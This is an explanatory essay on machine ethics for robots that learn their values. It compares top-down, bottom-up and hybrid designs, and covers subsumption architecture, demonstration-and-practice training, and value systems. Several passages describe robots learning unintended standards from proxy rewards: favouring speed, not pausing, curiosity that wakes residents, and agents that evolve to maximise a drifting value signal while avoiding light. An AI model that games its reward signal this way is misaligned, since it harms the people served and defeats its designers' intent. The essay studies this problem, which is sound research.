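# Robots that acquire values through interaction, and whether their conduct can be made morally reliable

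## What does it mean for a robot to acquire values from the bottom up?

A welding robot in a car factory is a pre-programmed system that repeats movements engineers specified before it reached the production line. Other robots acquire part of their behaviour, and the standards that steer it, from the bottom up, by acting in the world, receiving signals of success or failure, and changing in response. Bottom-up acquisition includes learning by a single robot, development in stages modelled on a child's, and artificial evolution, in which a computer copies and varies the better-performing control programs over many generations.

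Whether people can trust standards that a robot picked up this way is a question for machine ethics, a field that Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, describe as seeking to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. They wanted such a field because hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine, often no one person grasps how the parts will interact, and the builders commonly find that they cannot predict what it will do in a new situation. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, also distinguishes systems by how much their designers can foresee. If designers can foresee every option a simple system will meet, they can program a suitable response to each, which he calls operational morality. When a system has too much freedom of action for designers to foresee all its options, it needs functional morality,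 meaning some capacity of its own to assess moral considerations and respond to them.

### A care-home robot and the words for describing it

A robot in a care home might bring meals and drinks, give residents an arm to lean on when they walk, and learn from the results of its actions and from how people react. A spilled cup would count against whatever the robot had just done, and a thank-you would count in favour.

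The robot is an embodied system, meaning that it acts through a body with sensors and motors, so its actions change what it senses next. Perlo and Robey (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe such systems as able to exist in, learn from, reason about and act in the physical world, and they list physical harm among the risks. Having a body also affects how the robot learns. If it walks too fast with a frail resident, she may refuse its arm the next day, and it then can't keep learning how to walk with her. A program that learns from a fixed file of examples doesn't have this problem, because its mistakes don't change the file.

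A policy $\pi$ maps the situation a robot senses, $s$, to the action it takes, $a = \pi(s)$. Reward is the number that learning is meant to increase. Because the benefit of an action can come later (walking slowly to lunch with a resident today can make them willing to walk again tomorrow), the usual target is a sum of rewards over time, $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Learning adjusts $\pi$ to increase this sum on average.

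The reward has to come from somewhere. The value system is the part of the robot that produces the "good" or "bad" signal by which the rest learns: here, say, software that scores a smile at +1 and a spill at −5. A value is a standard that in fact steers the robot's choices or learning. (Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works with rewards, has its own use of "value", for the total reward a learner can expect from a given situation onward. That is a different sense of the word.)

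The values a robot learns need not match the scores it learns from. Suppose a robot that serves lunch learns from residents' smiles, and residents mostly smile when lunch comes quickly. The robot may end up prioritizing speed, although nobody wrote speed into its value system. To find out, staff would have to watch it serve someone who doesn't want fast service, such as a resident with a tremor who wants the tray to arrive slowly.

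### Having a value and caring about it

Speed, in that example, is one of the robot's values because it drives the robot's choices. Whether the robot cares about speed, or about anything, is a separate question, which Wallach raises when discussing punishment. Switching a robot off for misconduct seems pointless unless its builders have added something so that it will "care that it is being punished". He suggests they might have the system count a loss of power, or slower access to new information, as a failure to reach its goals, and reject actions that thwart those goals. A robot with that mechanism would avoid punishment, so avoiding punishment would be one of its values, but this would not show that the robot minds being punished.

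Philosophers who ask for more than steering set a demanding standard. James Moor proposed a four-step scale of ethical agents, which Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues review in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020). Full ethical agents, at the top, make explicit judgments and can justify them. So far only humans qualify, partly because of their consciousness and free will. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) reports that most experts think no existing computer system is a full moral agent to any meaningful extent. A learning robot also fits poorly on the step below, that of explicit ethical agents. An inspector can find an explicit agent's normative premises in its program or reasoning, whereas a learned standard may exist only as a pattern across a very large number of numerical settings.

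*Why Machine Ethics?* sets aside the question of whether a computer with the right program could have a mind. Allen and colleagues disagreed about the answer, but agreed that engineers can work on acceptable behaviour whatever it is. They aim to get artificial agents to act "as if they were moral agents". That seems right for the care home, up to a point, because a resident who stumbles needs a steady arm whether or not the robot has a mind. But they and Wallach both note that good moral judgment might require emotion, or some awareness of other people's states of mind. If it does, a robot without those capacities would behave worse, and engineers would have to deal with the question that Allen and colleagues deferred.

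### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005), in *Artificial Morality*, drew the division of machine ethics that researchers still use. In top-down design, the system evaluates its options using explicit principles or rules. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must not injure humans or let them come to harm, must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes a top-down design for real robots. It lets each user rank the robot's ethical dispositions, and scores options with a utility function inspired by utilitarianism, the theory that right action produces the most well-being overall.

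Bottom-up design starts from examples or experience. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million human annotations to predict how people would judge everyday acts. Delphi has no body and learned from judgments people had already recorded, while the care-home robot learns from the consequences of its actions. Both are bottom-up, as are behaviour-based robots, whose conduct arises from many simple links between sensors and motors.

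Hybrid design combines written principles with acquired behaviour. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, offer a worked case, also from a care facility. They begin with dilemmas on which ethicists agree, and describe each action by how far it satisfies (plus) or violates (minus) a set of duties. Take a resident who refuses medication. Telling a nurse scores +1 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting the resident's autonomy, and keeping quiet scores −1 and +1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −2), and in this case the agreed verdict is to tell the nurse. From a set of such verdicts a program infers a general principle. For medication it came out as follows, with each number measuring how much better notifying does than not notifying on that duty. Notify if

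- the difference on preventing harm is at least 1, or
- the difference on benefit is at least 3, or
- the differences are at least −1 on harm, −3 on benefit and −1 on autonomy, all together.

The first line settles the case above. Now suppose that no harm is expected, and that notifying would score 2 higher on benefit and 2 lower on autonomy. All three lines fail, and the robot leaves the resident alone. The Andersons imagine a robot, ETHEL, that re-sorts all its possible actions this way as circumstances change. It accepts a first "I'll take it later" but fetches a nurse when further delay would mean pain. They put a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, and Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, applied the method to a simulated and a physical eldercare robot. The principle is learned from ethicists' verdicts. Residents supply facts about the situation,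 but their reactions do not change the principle, whereas the care-home robot learns on the job.

Researchers long preferred the top-down route. In a 2020 survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues classified 48 ethical machines, of which most were top-down and a little under a quarter were hybrid. Only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on learning techniques, and around a quarter used a real or simulated robot. The survey excluded unvalidated simulations of evolving ethics, so it somewhat undercounts the work most relevant here, but it still indicates roughly how little of machine ethics had been about robots that learn.

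*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* gives two reasons for preferring these approaches: people can predict what the machine will do, and they can scrutinise how it decides. But engineers have to choose the principles, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that no ethical theory is accepted widely enough for them simply to implement it. Duties also conflict, and no computer could calculate all the consequences of an action, because they continue without limit. Learning might avoid these problems, since a robot could pick up from cases what nobody has managed to state as a rule. However, Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that the machine may learn the wrong rules, or fail on cases unlike the ones it trained on.

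### An ideal to be discovered

Top-down theories define what is moral and what isn't. Wallach writes that in bottom-up work the goal, if there is one, "functions more as an ideal to be discovered". Designers create an environment in which the system explores courses of action and earns rewards for praiseworthy behaviour. But a person or a piece of software has to recognise that behaviour, so the system still depends on a standard. In the care home, that standard consists of the residents' reactions and the software that scores them.

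People can often recognise good or bad conduct without a theory. A resident knows when the robot has gripped her arm too hard, and her wince gives the robot information that no rulebook author thought to include. This is the best argument for the bottom-up approach, and it holds as long as her reactions reflect what is good for her and the robot's sensors detect them.

Artificial evolution makes the difficulty plainer. A program that breeds robot controllers needs a measure of fitness to decide which ones to copy. Some theorists think that cooperation and fairness can emerge under ordinary selection, but selection favours them only where they raise fitness. A designer who wants more than that must write something moral into the fitness measure. Wallach finds it unclear what the right goal for an evolving moral agent would be, or how to define one usefully for a system that organises itself.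 The designer seems to face a dilemma, because a complete moral fitness measure would amount to a top-down theory, with all the problems of choosing one, while an incomplete measure would let selection shape the rest of the robot's conduct by whatever happens to succeed. *Why Machine Ethics?* points out that moral behaviour has no clear task specification, unlike winning at chess or cleaning floors.

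Reward also suits some moral theories better than others. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* observes that putting numbers on the outcomes of actions fits naturally with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge an act purely by its results. Suppose the care-home robot has told a resident that it will come back at four, and she has since forgotten. Many people would say that it should still come back. But if it doesn't, nothing spills and nobody frowns, so there is no bad result for the value system to score.

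### Four demands in one phrase

A morally reliable robot satisfies four conditions: its conduct follows the right standard, it does so across situations, it continues to do so over time, and other people have evidence to judge whether it does. A robot can satisfy any one of these conditions without satisfying the other three.

Philosophers have spent the most effort on the demand that a robot have the right standard. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider three standards for testing a machine and find fault with each. Popular opinion differs between cultures and once accepted slavery, experts in ethics disagree on fundamentals, and the law doesn't cover most everyday conduct, including most lies. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* leaves the choice to users and disclaims any guarantee that the robot will always behave ethically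 by universally accepted values. Anderson and Anderson would keep robots out of any domain where ethicists cannot agree. This disagreement probably matters less in a care home. Tolmeijer and colleagues also note that hard dilemmas are rare in ordinary life and that people largely agree on the rest, such as not scalding or dragging anyone and accepting a refusal. But even if a robot bases its choices on what residents want and can safely manage, its camera may miss a shaken head in a dim corridor, and the robot may then continue a walk that the resident has refused. Another month of learning may also change its standard. And if nobody kept records, the staff had no grounds for trusting the robot even while it deserved trust.

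Consistency is easier to achieve when the standard is bad. A care home robot that puts speed first will hurry every resident, however frail, everywhere in the building, and its behaviour on Monday morning will predict its behaviour that afternoon. An update based on the week's complaints may then make it put quiet first, a change no one outside the machine can see. It will apply the new priority just as uniformly, and residents who call for help will wait longest.

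For stability, Wallach asks for something like a virtuous character, built so deeply into an advanced system that the system neither could nor would dismantle it. But bad habits built in that deeply would be just as hard to remove. For three years, a robot could serve the loudest residents first at lunch and go by room number at night, regardless of who is thirsty, without its conduct ever drifting. It would be following a different poor standard in each setting, and if its makers had left no way to inspect it, a quiet resident's family could not find out why her water comes late.

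Learned behaviour starts furthest behind on the demand for evidence. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* explains that engineers can check explicit rules with long-established methods of program verification, but for a purely learned system they get probabilistic results that rest on strong assumptions. Over half of the machines in the 2020 survey came with only an informal evaluation or none, and the field had no benchmarks. Yet a robot could do well on evidence and badly on every other demand. For example, a care-home robot might have complete logs and a value system that any nurse can read. The logs may show that it brings drinks to the residents who smile at it, drops even this rule when the dining room is full, and changes its preferences from month to month. The nurse could then see that a man went without tea because Parkinson's disease had stiffened his face and he didn't smile.

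## How does a robot shaped by interaction differ from a pre-programmed one?

A nurse who can read a robot's scoring software may still be unable to predict the robot's next action. How well she can predict it depends on how engineers built the robot's behaviour.

According to Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), most AI researchers in the mid-1980s thought that a mobile robot needed three systems running in sequence. A sensing system turned sensor readings into a model of the world, a planning system used the model to decide what to do, and an execution system carried out the plan. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected that such a robot can't run until all three systems exist, and that changing one often forces changes in the systems next to it. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), he proposed building the robot out of whole behaviours instead, a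 design he called a subsumption architecture.

### Layers wired by hand

Brooks's robot was about 17 inches across and carried a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Its lowest layer, layer 0, kept it from touching anything. One program halted the robot if the sonar showed an object dead ahead. Another treated every object as pushing the robot away, with a force that fell with the square of the distance, so a chair one metre away pushed four times as hard as one two metres away. When the combined push was strong enough, a third program turned the robot and drove it away.

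Layer 1 makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds it picks a new heading, adjusts it for the pushes layer 0 has calculated, and sends the result to the motors in place of layer 0's command. Brooks calls this suppression, in which a higher layer's signal replaces a lower one's for a set time. A higher layer can also inhibit a lower one, which blocks a signal without replacing it. Layer 2 looks for open space in the distance and heads for it, and it stops the wandering while it looks. Layer 0, which Brooks debugged first and never altered afterwards, keeps running throughout, so the robot still avoids obstacles if the higher layers produce nothing in time.

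In several hours of running, the robot hit nothing, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. It also did things that no single program described. With only layer 0 on, two people could herd it through doorways because it moved away from both of them. When a sonar error gave it a goal on the far side of a wall, it drove up to the wall and stopped where the pull of the goal roughly balanced the push of the wall. A program in layer 2 then detected that the robot was idle and started looking for another destination.

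People often call a robot shaped by interaction "bottom-up", but the term conflates building conduct from simple parts with learning it. Brooks assembled his robot's conduct from simple parts, but he wired every part by hand and the robot learned nothing. When its uncalibrated sonars made it overshoot, he remarked that it would be interesting to adapt some settings in response, but he did not pursue the idea. His robot is a pre-programmed system, even though nobody specified the path it took through the machine room. Conversely, a robot can learn almost everything it does inside one huge network with no identifiable simple parts.

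Learning probably matters more than assembly to whether a robot can be trusted. The surprises in Brooks's robot came from combining standards he had chosen, such as keeping clear of objects. But a robot that learns can pick up a standard nobody chose, as the lunch-serving robot did with speed.

### Skills that build on one another

Developmental robotics uses child development as a model for how a robot might learn. Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental robotics*, describe a field that aims both to test theories of child development by building them into robots and to build better robots by borrowing from child development. Researchers start with a simple system, perhaps one with few sensors, study what it does, and add to it when the behaviour they want requires more.

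In rough outline, the borrowed ideas are that an infant learns to control its body by making spontaneous movements. Its early blurred vision and weak muscles help, because they leave it with less to cope with at once. Each skill supports later ones. Reaching for a cup, for example, requires a steady trunk and control of the gaze and head. Adults and other children also influence the infant's learning, and internal signals guide it towards what is worth attending to. A care-home robot raised this way might spend its first weeks learning how its own arm moves, then learn to follow a face, and only later learn from a carer how to hand someone a drink.

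Development differs from Brooks's layers in a way that affects safety. Brooks could finish layer 0 and rely on it from then on, but in development, later abilities grow out of earlier, less complete ones. Lungarella and colleagues warn that this process is messy, with spurts and even regressions. If the robot learned a poor grip early, it may have built its way of passing cups around that grip, and correcting the grip could disrupt the passing. In 2003 they considered the field to be in its infancy and still without an adequate set of design principles.

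### Demonstration, then practice

Many of today's robots learn in a less childlike way. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had trained this large language model, which could also handle images, to produce robot actions directly. Such a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "make me an espresso", into movements of the arms and grippers.

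*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot shaped by interaction. The company started with a network that had already learned from images and text, and trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and types of robot. It then added demonstrations of the particular job, such as folding laundry. At this stage the robot imitates, so it can at best match the demonstrations.

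Next, the robot practises. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and on some attempts an operator takes control to correct a mistake. The reward is −1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and a large penalty at the end of a failed one, so the robot does best by succeeding quickly. A second network learns to predict the total reward still to come, $V$. For an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps left. The engineers can then score a stretch of behaviour by its advantage:

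$$A = (\text{reward during the stretch}) + V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}$$

Suppose the second network predicts 100 more steps to fold a shirt, and ten steps later it predicts 80. Then $A = -10 - 80 + 100 = 10$, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. If it had dropped a sleeve and the new prediction were 105, $A$ would be −15. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold are labelled "positive" and the rest "negative". The policy trains on all the actions and their labels. When the robot works, its input includes the word "positive", which steers it towards the better actions. Amin and colleagues label every human correction positive. They note that this makes sense if experts always correct well, but that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections.

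After practice, the robot succeeded on at least about 90% of attempts at every task except folding diverse laundry. Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on that task and on making espresso. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Later systems learn from the pooled practice of many robots. *Learning While Deploying* (May 2026) reports an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks for a single policy trained on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used 96 robots, on jobs such as folding T-shirts, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. Average success over five tasks was 36.3% after demonstrations, 81.0% after human corrections and 97.3% after the robots had learned from their own attempts. The researchers ran 120 trials per task on two robots that had contributed no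 training data, and the policies beat people operating the robots remotely by an average of 16.7 percentage points.

In the last stage the robots copied only successful attempts, but their failures determined which successes counted most in training. For each failure, the software took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end, searched the fleet's successes for similar moments, and trained more heavily on what the successful robots had done there. With 16 robots learning to pack phones, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 86.7% with the search and fell to 64.2% without it.

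These results show impressive manual skill. They measure how many shirts were folded and phones packed, as judged by a person applying a definition of success. A robot could score well on all of them and still be rough with anyone who got in its way.

### A napkin on a lunch tray

Suppose the care-home robot is clearing trays after lunch. A resident has wrapped her dentures in a paper napkin and left it beside her plate. An experienced carer would check the napkin, but nobody who built the robot thought of this.

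A pre-programmed robot might have a rule that when a resident has stopped eating for ten minutes, it takes the tray and puts any napkins in the bin. If a resident has wrapped her dentures in a napkin, the robot correctly identifies the napkin and throws the dentures away with it. She reaches out to stop it, but its only rule about reaching hands concerns hot drinks, so it carries on. It would do the same the next day because its rules don't change with experience.

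A robot with an acquired policy has watched carers clear trays and then practised the task. In the demonstrations, carers paused when a resident reached towards the tray, usually because she wanted the rest of her pudding. The robot may pause in the same way when this resident reaches out, and so save her dentures, even though it has learned nothing about dentures. But if its reward resembled the one for folding laundry, every second of pausing reduced the reward and a cleared tray counted as a success, so the robot may have learned during practice not to pause. Staff would have to test the robot to find out which had happened.

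In the pre-programmed robot, the standard that sends the dentures to the bin is a line of code that treats napkins as rubbish. A programmer can read that line and could explain it to a nurse in a sentence. The robot shaped by interaction has no such line, only the settings of a network, about five billion of them in a recent model. People can read the training data, including the demonstrations and success labels, but they can't work out from it what standard the robot learned. Newer designs put part of the standard into words. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on good and bad attempts, with notes on each one's speed, quality and mistakes, so that an operator can ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. A nurse could read that request, but she still couldn't read what the network counts as a mistake.

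The home might not even have the robot's neural network on its premises. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets customers upload data, adapt a model on company-managed computers, and run their robots over a hosted connection. A manager could change how the robot treats residents by uploading a week of recordings, but could judge the result only by the robot's behaviour.

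In situations the programmer didn't foresee, a narrow rule either misfires, as it did with the napkin, or doesn't apply. A learned policy will usually still act, often by extending what it did in similar situations, and this can work well. Ai and colleagues got their model to fold laundry on a type of robot that had no laundry training, and talked it step by step through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. But a robot can also cope with surprises without learning. Brooks's robot got away from the wall because he had given it a general response to being idle, and a programmer could likewise have made the care-home robot stop whenever a resident reaches for something it is holding.

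The two robots differ most in how they are repaired. The programmer can add a line telling the robot to leave folded napkins for a carer, and can foresee the drawback, which is a lot of dirty napkins left on tables. A learned fault has no line to edit, so engineers give the robot more practice instead. Amin and colleagues did this with a robot that often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They counted only folds with the collar up as successes, ran two rounds of practice with 600 attempts each, and ended with a 97% success rate. So engineers can train out a specific fault without any new demonstrations. But this was one orange T-shirt that always started flat on the table, and if every attempt had run to its 200-second limit, each round would have taken about 33 hours of robot time. To fix the napkin problem the same way, someone would have to stage hundreds of lunches with something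 hidden in the napkin.

Retraining can also make a robot worse at its tasks. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the policy became worse at stool assembly and phone packing after practice with only eight robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a workflow that helps with this, in which engineers collect experience in batches, update the policy between batches, and check each update independently on the physical robot. The care home would want those checks to cover walking and serving drinks as well as napkins, since the robot keeps changing as it learns on the job.

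### The case for rules that people can read

Top-down design calls for moral principles, such as that the robot must not throw away residents' belongings, and a line of code about napkins is not yet such a principle. In *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* (2023), the philosopher Cook bases the case for such principles on the two advantages already mentioned, predictability and scrutability.

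A robot can be predictable in this sense even if no one can foresee its every movement. Cook cites a description of Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose programmers couldn't predict its individual moves but had good reason to expect that they would tend towards a win. If engineers can turn a robot's principle into a working procedure, as Cook assumes for the sake of argument, people could have similar confidence that the robot will satisfy the principle, whatever means it finds. That confidence is a matter of degree, and it would be much lower if the procedure satisfied the principle only half the time.

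The argument from scrutability is that people can follow a machine's reasoning more easily if they designed its decision procedure than if the machine keeps rewriting it, though Cook grants that they might not be able to follow every decision. Being able to inspect the procedure also guards against its makers, who might be tempted to favour particular people. If a care-home robot were programmed to bring water first to residents in the expensive rooms, an inspector could find the instruction, but would need records of how long each resident waited to find the same behaviour in a robot that had learned it.

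Both arguments have force, but they support less than they seem to. Staff can work out what a rule will do in a case they have thought of, but the napkin caused trouble because nobody had thought of it. Brooks could read every part of his robot and still had to run it to see how the parts behaved together. A learned policy can be quite predictable even when people can't read it. After 120 trials, people have a fair idea of how often a robot will pack a phone correctly, as long as conditions stay similar. A robot also needs to recognise a belonging before it can apply a principle about belongings. If it does that with a trained network, as a robot with cameras very likely would, people can read the principle but not how the robot decides what counts as a belonging.

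### Ethics from a manual

A deeper worry is that no one can write ethical judgment down as instructions. Cook calls this the technical manual objection and takes it from the philosopher Julia Annas. In *Being Virtuous and Doing the Right Thing* (2003), Annas responds to the complaint that virtue ethics, which puts good character at the centre of morality, can't tell people what to do. She replies that it can, in the only sense that anyone should want from an ethical theory. She rejects the idea that a theory should work like a computer manual, giving specific and decisive answers to whoever looks them up. According to study questions from Oxford University Press, she draws a comparison with building, where a novice consults experts but a fully skilled builder doesn't need to.

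The objection to top-down robots follows from this. Most people would not consider someone wise who settled every moral question by looking up the answer, and they shouldn't consider a machine wise for doing the same. Cook gives an example with three plausible principles: deception is bad, undeserved suffering is bad, and deserved pleasure is good. If the only way to spare someone undeserved suffering is to deceive them, the principles conflict, and nothing in them determines which should give way. Years of experience might help a person decide. Engineers could give the principles different weights, as Cook suggests elsewhere in the paper, but they would be relying on their own intuitions to do so.

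Cook accepts the objection for machines meant to make decisions such as which patient a doctor should treat first, where many considerations matter and no procedure settles the answer. Cook rejects it for machines that work where the answers are fairly uncontroversial, and prefers top-down design for these because people can predict and scrutinise it. Humans would keep making the difficult decisions. Cook expects many machine ethicists to find this disappointing, and answers the worry that AI will soon be everywhere by pointing out that people can choose where to let it make ethical decisions.

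One of Cook's supporting arguments is weaker. Cook doubts that people using an ethical manual would do measurably better than practising doctors if researchers tested them across many cases. If they did, Cook says, the result would show that the doctors were unreliable rather than that the manual was reliable. But a patient would probably care more about who made fewer mistakes than about that distinction.

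The objection doesn't support robots that learn, either. It is based on the value of experience, and a robot that has practised on thousands of shirts has experience of a kind, but it learned from whether the collar faced up. The practice that Amin and colleagues describe makes a robot better at whatever its labels count as success. Annas holds that virtue has an emotional side as well as an intellectual one, and some theorists believe that only a body and an upbringing could provide the emotional side.

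Cook's division of labour suits much of the work in a care home. Everyone agrees that the robot shouldn't throw away a resident's teeth or take her plate while she is eating, so engineers can write those rules down. But something must also detect when an easy case has become a hard one. If a resident says she has finished and has barely touched her lunch, the robot can take the tray. If she does the same on the third day running, she may be ill, or she may have decided to stop eating. The robot would still be following its rule correctly if it took the tray, but the people who should decide what to do wouldn't know that a decision was needed.

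## Where do a learning robot's first standards of good and bad come from?

Learning can't favour the actions that lead to better outcomes until something marks some outcomes as better than others. For the robot that practised folding an orange T-shirt, people set the standard by counting a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. Without their labels, its cameras would have recorded some collars facing up and some facing down, and nothing in the recordings would have made either one better. A care-home robot could likewise learn from experience alone that a crash and a wet floor follow whenever it tilts a full cup. It could become very good at predicting spills and still have no reason to avoid them.

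When nobody labels outcomes as good or bad for a robot, its value system has to. Krichmar and Röhrbein (2013), in *Value and reward based learning in neurorobots*, call a value system "a basic assumption of what is good and bad for an agent". "Assumption" fits because the robot learns from the value system's signal and has no independent way to find out that the signal is wrong.

### A taste for conductive blocks

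The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed value systems as part of a theory of how brains develop. Rohde and Di Paolo (2006), in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, summarise the theory as a kind of natural selection inside one brain. An infant makes many different movements, and when one goes well, the connections between the nerve cells involved grow stronger. The value system determines what counts as going well. For reaching, it would become active when the hand comes close to the target. Evolution set its criteria before birth, and the circuits that move the arm contain no criteria themselves. Because the value system specifies only the result, a child with long arms and a child with short arms can learn different movements from the same signal.

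*Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes a robot built on this plan. Darwin VII had a camera, two microphones and a gripper that measured how well a steel block conducted electricity, which Edelman calls its sense of taste. Its simulated brain had about 20,000 units and 450,000 connections. The researchers wired its value system to treat high conductance as good, and gave it striped blocks that conducted well and blotchy ones that conducted badly. At first the robot reacted only to taste. After about ten encounters it reacted to sight alone, and more than 90% of the time it gripped the striped blocks and backed away from the blotchy ones.

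Neuroscientists distinguish innate value from acquired value, as Lungarella and colleagues explain, and Darwin VII had both. It acquired its preference for stripes, and when further experiments swapped the good and bad associations, it learned the new ones. No experience could change its innate preference for conductance, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. If they had built in the opposite preference, the same brain would presumably have learned to seek out blotches.

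An acquired standard can also outlast the thing that produced it. Darwin X, a later robot, learned to find a hidden platform that its value system treated as good. When the researchers took the platform away, the robot kept searching where the platform had been.

### How much should a value system specify?

Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier applied Edelman's idea to robotics in their 1999 book *Understanding Intelligence*. They argued that an autonomous robot needs its own means of judging what is good for it. They also noted that a very specific value system restricts what the robot can learn to do, while a very general one gives it too little guidance.

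Suppose the care-home robot's value system responds only when a cup lands on the mat to the right of a plate. The robot will quickly learn to put cups there, but it will learn nothing about bringing tea to a resident who is ill in bed. A value system that responds whenever residents are content would cover the tea and much else. But a resident's mood may improve only after the robot has performed hundreds of actions, and the signal would barely indicate which of them helped.

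Curiosity is one attempt at a general signal that still guides behaviour. Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, describe an experiment in which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues put an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, in a playground and gave it a motivation to learn new things. The robot started with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those with nothing to learn. It therefore followed a sensible curriculum that nobody had to write. However, curiosity favours whatever is learnable, whether or not it is good for people. A care-home robot could learn a great deal by waking residents at night and observing how they react.

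It is hard to say which of these signals works best. Merrick (2010) pointed out that researchers had paired their value systems with different learning methods and judged the results by different measures. The paper proposed a common neural network that could incorporate several value systems.

### A robot that seeks light

The developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska raised a more basic objection in 1997, when she asked whether a value system was a "vestigial ghost in the machine", a remnant of the old idea that a mind sits inside the body and directs it. Many of the roboticists who liked value systems had, like Brooks, rejected designs in which a central planner tells the body what to do. Yet a value system applies preset criteria to a preset choice of sensor readings, and so directs everything the robot learns. It fails if those sensors fail, and it can handle only situations that someone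 foresaw. Rutkowska thought that real flexibility needs a more general-purpose kind of value.

Rohde and Di Paolo asked whether a value signal could instead be part of a robot's ordinary interaction with its surroundings. They simulated a round, two-wheeled agent with two light sensors, one pointing 60 degrees left and the other 60 degrees right. Each sensor detects only whether there is light within its range, not how far away the light is. In each trial, four to six lights appear one after another, at random angles and distances.

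An evolutionary program bred the agent's neural network in populations of 30. It selected agents for approaching the lights and also for producing a signal, $E$, that matched how close they were. The fitness measure was

$$F = F_D \cdot F_E + 0.001\,F_D$$

where $F_D$ scores the approach and $F_E$ scores the signal. Because the main term is a product, an agent that found every light but reported its progress badly would score almost nothing. The small second term gave evolution something to work with at the start, before any agent could report at all.

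The network that Rohde and Di Paolo analysed in detail used one neuron to produce $E$ from the two sensors alone.

| Sensors detecting light | Signal $E$ | What the agent does | What this usually means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | about 0 | drives slowly, drifting right | it has not found the light |
| Right only | about 0 | turns sharply right | it is turning towards the light |
| Both | about 0.5 | drives almost straight | it is on its way |
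| Left only | about 0.8 | turns left | it is circling the light |

This standard is absurd by itself, since there is nothing good about having a light on one's left. But the signal followed the agent's real distance from the light very closely because of how the agent moves. It turns right until its left sensor picks up the light, then keeps the light in that sensor's range. As it approaches, the light repeatedly leaves the right sensor's range, and each time the agent makes a short left turn to bring it back. The straight stretches between these turns get shorter as the agent nears the light. If the agent spends 90% of its time on straight stretches and 10% turning left, $E$ averages 0.53, and if it spends half its time on each, $E$ averages 0.65. When it arrives, it circles with the light always on its left, and $E$ stays at 0.8.

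Next, Rohde and Di Paolo replaced the fitness measure with $E$ itself, so that the program bred whichever agents produced the highest signal. They left the neuron that produces $E$ unchanged and allowed evolution to change only the strengths of three connections from the sensors to the motors. Light-seeking deteriorated quickly, although the connections had changed only slightly, and after 50 generations the agent avoided the light.

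The agent could get a high $E$ by keeping the light on its left, even while driving in a large circle far away, so the breeding had not gone wrong. Rohde and Di Paolo call this semantic drift, in which a learning signal loses its original meaning as the behaviour around it changes. The drift reinforces itself because the signal keeps altering the behaviour, which in turn changes what the signal indicates.

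The neuron and its connections to the sensors never changed, so an engineer could not have prevented any of this by locking the value system's code against editing. Suppose the care-home robot scores a raised hand as a greeting. While it approaches residents slowly from the front, most raised hands are greetings. Then it learns that more hands go up when it approaches quickly. Residents are now shielding their faces, but the software still counts each raised hand as a greeting.

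In the same paper, Rohde and Di Paolo found that when evolution could change both the agent's movement and its signal, good solutions repeatedly deteriorated. On average, the agents did better at both tasks when they held the movement fixed. The signal was very sensitive to small changes in behaviour, which helps explain why it decayed so fast. They also evolved agents in which the signal could influence the rest of the network. In some of these, the "value" neuron merely relayed an inverted copy of the right sensor's reading, which helped the agent turn left. Someone who found an internal signal that rose and fell with a robot's success could easily mistake it for the robot's standard of success.

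### Fixed or adrift

Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that an "embodied value system" is a contradiction in terms. Their argument amounts to a dilemma:

1. To learn from its own experience, a robot needs a signal that marks some outcomes as better than others.
2. Either that signal stands apart from the robot's changing body and behaviour, and keeps its meaning whatever the robot does, or it is bound up with them.
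3. If it stands apart, someone decided in advance what counts as good. The robot then has a pre-programmed standard under another name, which covers only what its designers foresaw and leaves no room for fundamentally new values.
4. If it is bound up with the body and behaviour, learning can change what the signal means, and the rest of the robot has no standard by which to detect the change.
5. So a robot's first standards are either pre-programmed or liable to lose their meaning.

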